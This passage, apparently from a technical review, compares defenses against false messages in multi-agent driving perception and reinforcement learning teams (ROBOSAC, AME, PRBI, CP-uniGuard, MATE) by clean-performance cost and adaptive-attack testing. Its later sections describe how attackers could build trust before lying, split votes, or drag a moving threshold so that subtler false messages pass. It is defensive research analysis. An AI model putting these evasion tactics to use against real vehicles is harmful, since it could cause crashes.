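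Computing time is also less of an obstacle here. Tao and colleagues' attack handles 16 to 30 frames per second on a single graphics card, and the shifting attack needs 36 milliseconds per frame. For both, the attacker still has to control a participating car and do a lot of preparation, and most of the evidence comes from simulation.

Researchers who test their own defense face none of these obstacles, since they already have the networks, the simulator and usually an attack. For their adaptive test, Xue and colleagues reran their existing attack training with the filter in place. Even if few attackers know the defense, a buyer can use the result to see how much of the measured protection depends on the attacker not knowing it.

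### What each paper reports

The next table covers the main comparisons in the papers that introduced seven defenses. "Partly" means the paper includes a limited version of the test, and "not needed" means the defense does not rely on an assumed number of attackers.

| Defense | Undefended clean | Defended clean | No communication | Oracle | Adaptive attack | Wrong attacker budget | Number of seeds |
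|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AME | reported | reported | partly | absent | reported | reported | reported (5) |
| R-MACRL | reported | absent | absent | absent | partly | absent | reported (5) |
| ADMAC | reported | reported | absent | absent | partly | partly | reported (5) |
| ROBOSAC | reported | absent | reported | partly | absent | partly | absent |
| MADE | reported | reported | reported | reported | absent | not needed | absent |
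| CP-Guard | reported | absent | reported | absent | absent | not needed | absent |
| CP-Guard+ | reported | absent | absent | absent | partly | not needed | absent |

Several of the "partly" entries are generous. ADMAC and CP-Guard+ get "partly" for adaptive attacks because their developers tried attack types left out of training. R-MACRL gets it because the retrained attacker faced only the single filter. ROBOSAC's oracle entry is based on a score with three honest helpers, although an oracle could have used four. For the attacker budget, ROBOSAC gets "partly" because it has a procedure for estimating an unknown attacker share, and ADMAC gets it because the number of false messages varies from step to step.

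Every paper reports the undefended team's clean score, but only three of the seven report the defended team's. AME is the only defense that fully meets both criteria, a defended clean run and an adaptive attack, but its paper shows the rewards only in plots. So none of these papers states how many points a team loses by using a defense that has also withstood an attacker trained against it.

ROBOSAC, CP-Guard and CP-Guard+ omit the clean run, but they could have included it without new training. Each paper already used the trained detector, the defense and the unattacked frames to produce other scores.

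## Can a team avoid the cost when nobody is attacking?

A team that runs its defense all the time has to accept the clean cost even when nobody is attacking. Whether that is worthwhile on average depends on how common attacks are, as the earlier estimate for MADE showed. Let c be the clean cost, g the performance that the defense saves under attack, and q the share of frames with an attack. Adding the defense changes the average score by

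q·g − (1 − q)·c

which is positive when q is greater than c / (c + g).

For ROBOSAC, g is 37.6 points of average precision, based on Li and colleagues' scores, and c is 3.3 points, the clean cost estimated earlier. ROBOSAC improves the average score if attacks affect more than 3.3 / (37.6 + 3.3), or about 8%, of frames. If they affect only 1%, an undefended car scores 2.9 points higher on average than one using ROBOSAC. A defense that became strict only during attacks could avoid most of that loss.

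### Why an average can mislead

Average precision is the wrong unit for the break-even calculation when a few errors matter far more than the rest. Tao and colleagues' newest attack can make a car appear where there is none, yet it lowers average precision by only 1.8 points, which is the most any defense could recover. A defense that loses 3.3 points when nobody is attacking would therefore break even only if about 65% of frames were attacked. A developer who relied on this figure would leave cars open to an attack that could make them brake hard in traffic.

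The formula still works if c and g are rates of dangerous errors. Suppose a defense discards the only message showing a pedestrian once in every 10,000 clean frames, and prevents a pedestrian from being missed once in every 20 attacked frames. It then prevents more misses than it causes if attacks affect more than 0.2% of frames. If it discarded such a message once in every 1,000 clean frames, the threshold would be 2%. Li and colleagues do not count these errors, so the threshold for ROBOSAC is unknown.

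The formula also treats the attack rate as fixed, but attackers choose when to attack. Attacking 1% of frames takes 36 seconds of each hour, and an attacker can use those seconds at junctions where the receiver depends on its teammates. Attackers may also strike more often once they learn that a defense is off, so a low attack rate among defended cars is weak evidence that the cars could do without it.

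### Trusting everyone first

Li and colleagues designed a probing procedure for receivers that do not know the attacker share. With five teammates, it works as follows:

1. The receiver fuses the data from all five teammates and compares the result with its own detections. If the two agree, it concludes that there are no attackers and stops.
2. If they disagree, it tries a random group of four, then three, two and one, with a budget of five tries per frame.
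3. When a group agrees, the receiver stops trying groups of that size or smaller.
4. It keeps trying larger groups, because an earlier failure may have been an unlucky draw, until it has used up the tries allowed for each size.

The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Attackers among five teammates | Total tries | Frames until the final estimate | Runs with the right estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
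| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 90% |
| 2 | 20.5 | 2.1 | 90% |
| 3 | 37.9 | 3.1 | 100% |
| 4 | 59 | 1.3 | 100% |
| 5 | 77 | 0 | 100% |

The procedure allows at most 77 tries: one for the full team, then 9, 19, 27 and 21 for groups of four, three, two and one. At five tries per frame, using them all takes about three seconds. The estimate is right immediately when all five are attackers because it starts at 100% and drops only when a group agrees.

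With one or two attackers, the average estimates were 2 percentage points too high, which would happen if one run in ten counted one attacker too many. An exact calculation gives a similar error rate. With one attacker, only one group of four is entirely honest, and nine random tries miss it 13% of the time.

With no attackers, the receiver keeps all five helpers, so it should be as accurate as an undefended car. Li and colleagues report the number of tries for this case but not the accuracy. The ten runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because there is only one way to choose five teammates out of five. Unless the runs started from different frames, they repeated the same test.

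The first try is also the one honest teammates are most likely to fail, because a larger group tends to reveal more objects. Suppose the receiver sees ten cars, each teammate reveals one more, and the difference measure is again the share of boxes without a partner. At the usual threshold of 0.3, three teammates pass with a difference of 3/13 (0.23) and four pass with 4/14 (0.29), but five fail with 5/15 (0.33). The receiver would therefore accept a group of four and label the fifth honest teammate an attacker.

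In a fixed team, a ROBOSAC receiver can also store which teammates it has accepted. With one attacker among five teammates, this raised average precision from 77.5 to 78.8. But a stored group of three still leaves out honest teammates. To avoid losing performance when nobody is attacking, the receiver would have to start by probing and then store the whole team.

### Switching between subset sizes

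Sun and colleagues suggest training several AME networks with different subset sizes k and choosing among them during use. In a nine-agent team, AME with k = 8 uses every message and loses no performance when nobody is attacking, while k = 2 protects against two attackers. Sun and colleagues did not test a rule for switching between the networks.

A good rule is hard to find. With k = 8 there is only one subset, so the receiver has no votes to compare. It could run the k = 2 vote in the background and follow that vote whenever the two methods choose different actions, but this would remove the benefit of the larger k. The larger k helps only when the actions differ, for example because a single teammate has seen the food, and the rule would ignore it in those cases.

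The receiver could instead follow the report and remember whether the food was there. In FoodCollector, a receiver that follows a false report makes a detour and then trusts the sender less. This is a poor way to learn whom to trust when the first false report can cause a crash.

Sun and colleagues give the example of switching to a larger k when the winning action has too few votes. This helps if honest subsets disagree because each contains too little information. But an attacker could split the vote to trigger the switch. With two false messages among eight, moving from k = 2 to k = 3 raises the share of subsets that contain at least one from 46% to 64%.

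### Adjusting the threshold

*CP-uniGuard* moves its threshold during use toward the midpoint between a high honest score and a low malicious one. The receiver takes these from two lists of recent scores, one for those it judged honest and one for those it judged malicious. In the paper's plots, the threshold settles near 0.4 from different starting values. Average precision was between 79.3 and 80.2 when the threshold started between 0.001 and 0.5, and 76.7 when it started at 0.8.

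These results do not establish what happens when nobody attacks. The threshold changes only after both lists contain a minimum number of scores. If the starting threshold accepts every honest group, the malicious list stays empty, so the threshold does not change and the defense has no cost.

If the starting threshold rejects some honest groups, their scores fill the malicious list. Suppose honest scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8. Under the published rule, with the 95th and 5th percentiles as the high and low scores, the threshold would settle at 0.6 and the receiver would reject half of its honest groups. Real scores may be less spread out, but checking this requires a run without attackers.

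### Estimating trust over time

PRBI, a 2026 defense by Yu and colleagues, assumes that the first frame is correct and compares each later frame's detections with the previous frame's. A sharp drop in similarity triggers its group tests. Yu and colleagues found that similarity between frames averaged about 0.8 without an attack and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack. The gap is wide enough to set a threshold that seldom raises a false warning.

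However, some changes are large even without an attack. If the receiver has detected ten cars and a bus then pulls away to reveal ten more, the similarity falls to 0.5. Both test groups could then look suspicious, because each is compared with the frame in which the bus still hid the new cars.

In tests with attackers, PRBI misjudged 6% of honest vehicles when the attacker share was 40%, and none when it was 20%, 60% or 80%. Yu and colleagues attribute these errors to a statistical test that ended the search too early. The similarity measurements come from attack-free driving, but they do not measure how many honest vehicles PRBI would exclude without attackers or how much accuracy it would lose.

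MATE, a 2025 defense, gives each agent a trust score based on how well its observations agree with those of other agents. It has to track objects and work out which agents should be able to see them. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* reports that MATE raised false alarms about honest teammates in more than a fifth of cases before the attack began.

The next table summarizes the tests of the methods that could reduce the clean cost.

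| Method | No attackers | Attackers | Attackers who first earn trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC's probing | number of tries and estimated share | tested | not tested |
| ROBOSAC with a remembered team | not tested | tested | not tested |
| AME with several subset sizes | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| CP-uniGuard's moving threshold | not tested | tested | not tested |
| PRBI | similarity between frames | tested | outside its assumptions |

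### Attackers who wait

An attacker can send honest messages until the receiver trusts it. Against ROBOSAC's probing, one honest frame may be enough. Li and colleagues assume that the share of attackers never changes, and their procedure does not restart once it has estimated that share. A receiver that has accepted the whole team and stopped checking has no protection when the attack begins.

If the receiver still checks every frame, it will notice a crude attack. But because it now expects no attackers, it tries the same group of five every time, then falls back on its own sensors even though four teammates are honest. Restarting the probing after a failed check would solve this. With one attacker, the search would take about eight tries, or two frames. Checking every frame also takes time, because each frame needs a separate detection from the receiver's own scan.

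On average, trusting first can still be worthwhile. An undefended frame under attack loses 37.6 points, as much as the receiver gains by trusting first in about 11 clean frames. An attack that goes unnoticed for one second therefore cancels the gains from about 11 seconds of normal driving. But a car at 50 kilometers per hour travels 14 meters in that second, and the attacker can choose where on the road that happens.

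A longer memory does not solve the problem. Suppose a teammate's trust score is the share of its past messages that proved true. After 100 honest messages, an attacker can send 100 false ones before its score falls to one half. If only the last ten messages count, five false ones lower the score to one half, but ten honest messages then restore full trust.

The receiver could instead exclude a teammate permanently after one failed check, but this would soon remove honest teammates too. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame and independent errors, half would be gone within 14 frames, or less than three seconds. Even at 0.1%, half would be gone in a little over two minutes. A practical defense has to let excluded teammates return, which also gives attackers another chance.

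Sun and colleagues tested a way to identify false senders from their behavior over time. They computed the action the receiver would choose from each teammate's message alone and measured how far it was from the median action. Over twenty episodes, the two hacked teammates had a larger average distance than the six honest ones. An attacker that lied in one step out of twenty would raise its average by about a twentieth as much as one that lied in every step. An honest teammate that often reported food nobody else had seen could also have a large average distance.

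PRBI depends on attackers failing every group test. Its estimate of a vehicle's honesty stays at zero only until the vehicle is in a group that passes. An attacker that alternates between false and honest messages can pass some tests, after which the receiver may use its data again. Yu and colleagues' proof that PRBI finds the right number of attackers does not cover this behavior.

*CP-uniGuard* acknowledges that an attacker who knows the recent scores could keep its messages just inside the moving threshold. Attackers could also lower the threshold. If the high honest score is 0.8 and the low malicious score is 0.3, the threshold is the midpoint, 0.55. If one attacker sends enough blatantly false messages with scores near zero, the midpoint falls to 0.4, and a second attacker can then send a subtler message that would have failed before. *CP-uniGuard* proposes long-term monitoring and random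 changes to the defense as future work, but randomly varying the strictness could also reject honest groups.

The imitation argument behind Sundaram and Gharesifard's theorem also applies to methods that start from trust, so any switching rule can reduce the clean cost only to the extent that attackers eventually do something honest teammates would not.

### Teams that keep changing

Trust takes time to build, and vehicles may not stay together long enough. Two cars that can exchange data within 200 meters and drive toward each other at 50 kilometers per hour each are in range for about 14 seconds, or 72 frames at five frames per second. PRBI's estimate of the number of attackers took about 100 frames to settle in a team of 15 vehicles, so the cars would have separated before then.

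A car surrounded by unfamiliar cars has to decide how to treat their messages before it has any evidence about them. If it trusts them, it loses no performance when nobody is attacking, but it may be exposed to the first attack. If it starts with a strict defense, it may lose their help for the whole encounter. Cars could share trust scores, but an attacker could falsify those messages too. Warehouse robots that work together every day have much more time to learn which teammates to trust, although a trusted robot can still be hacked later.
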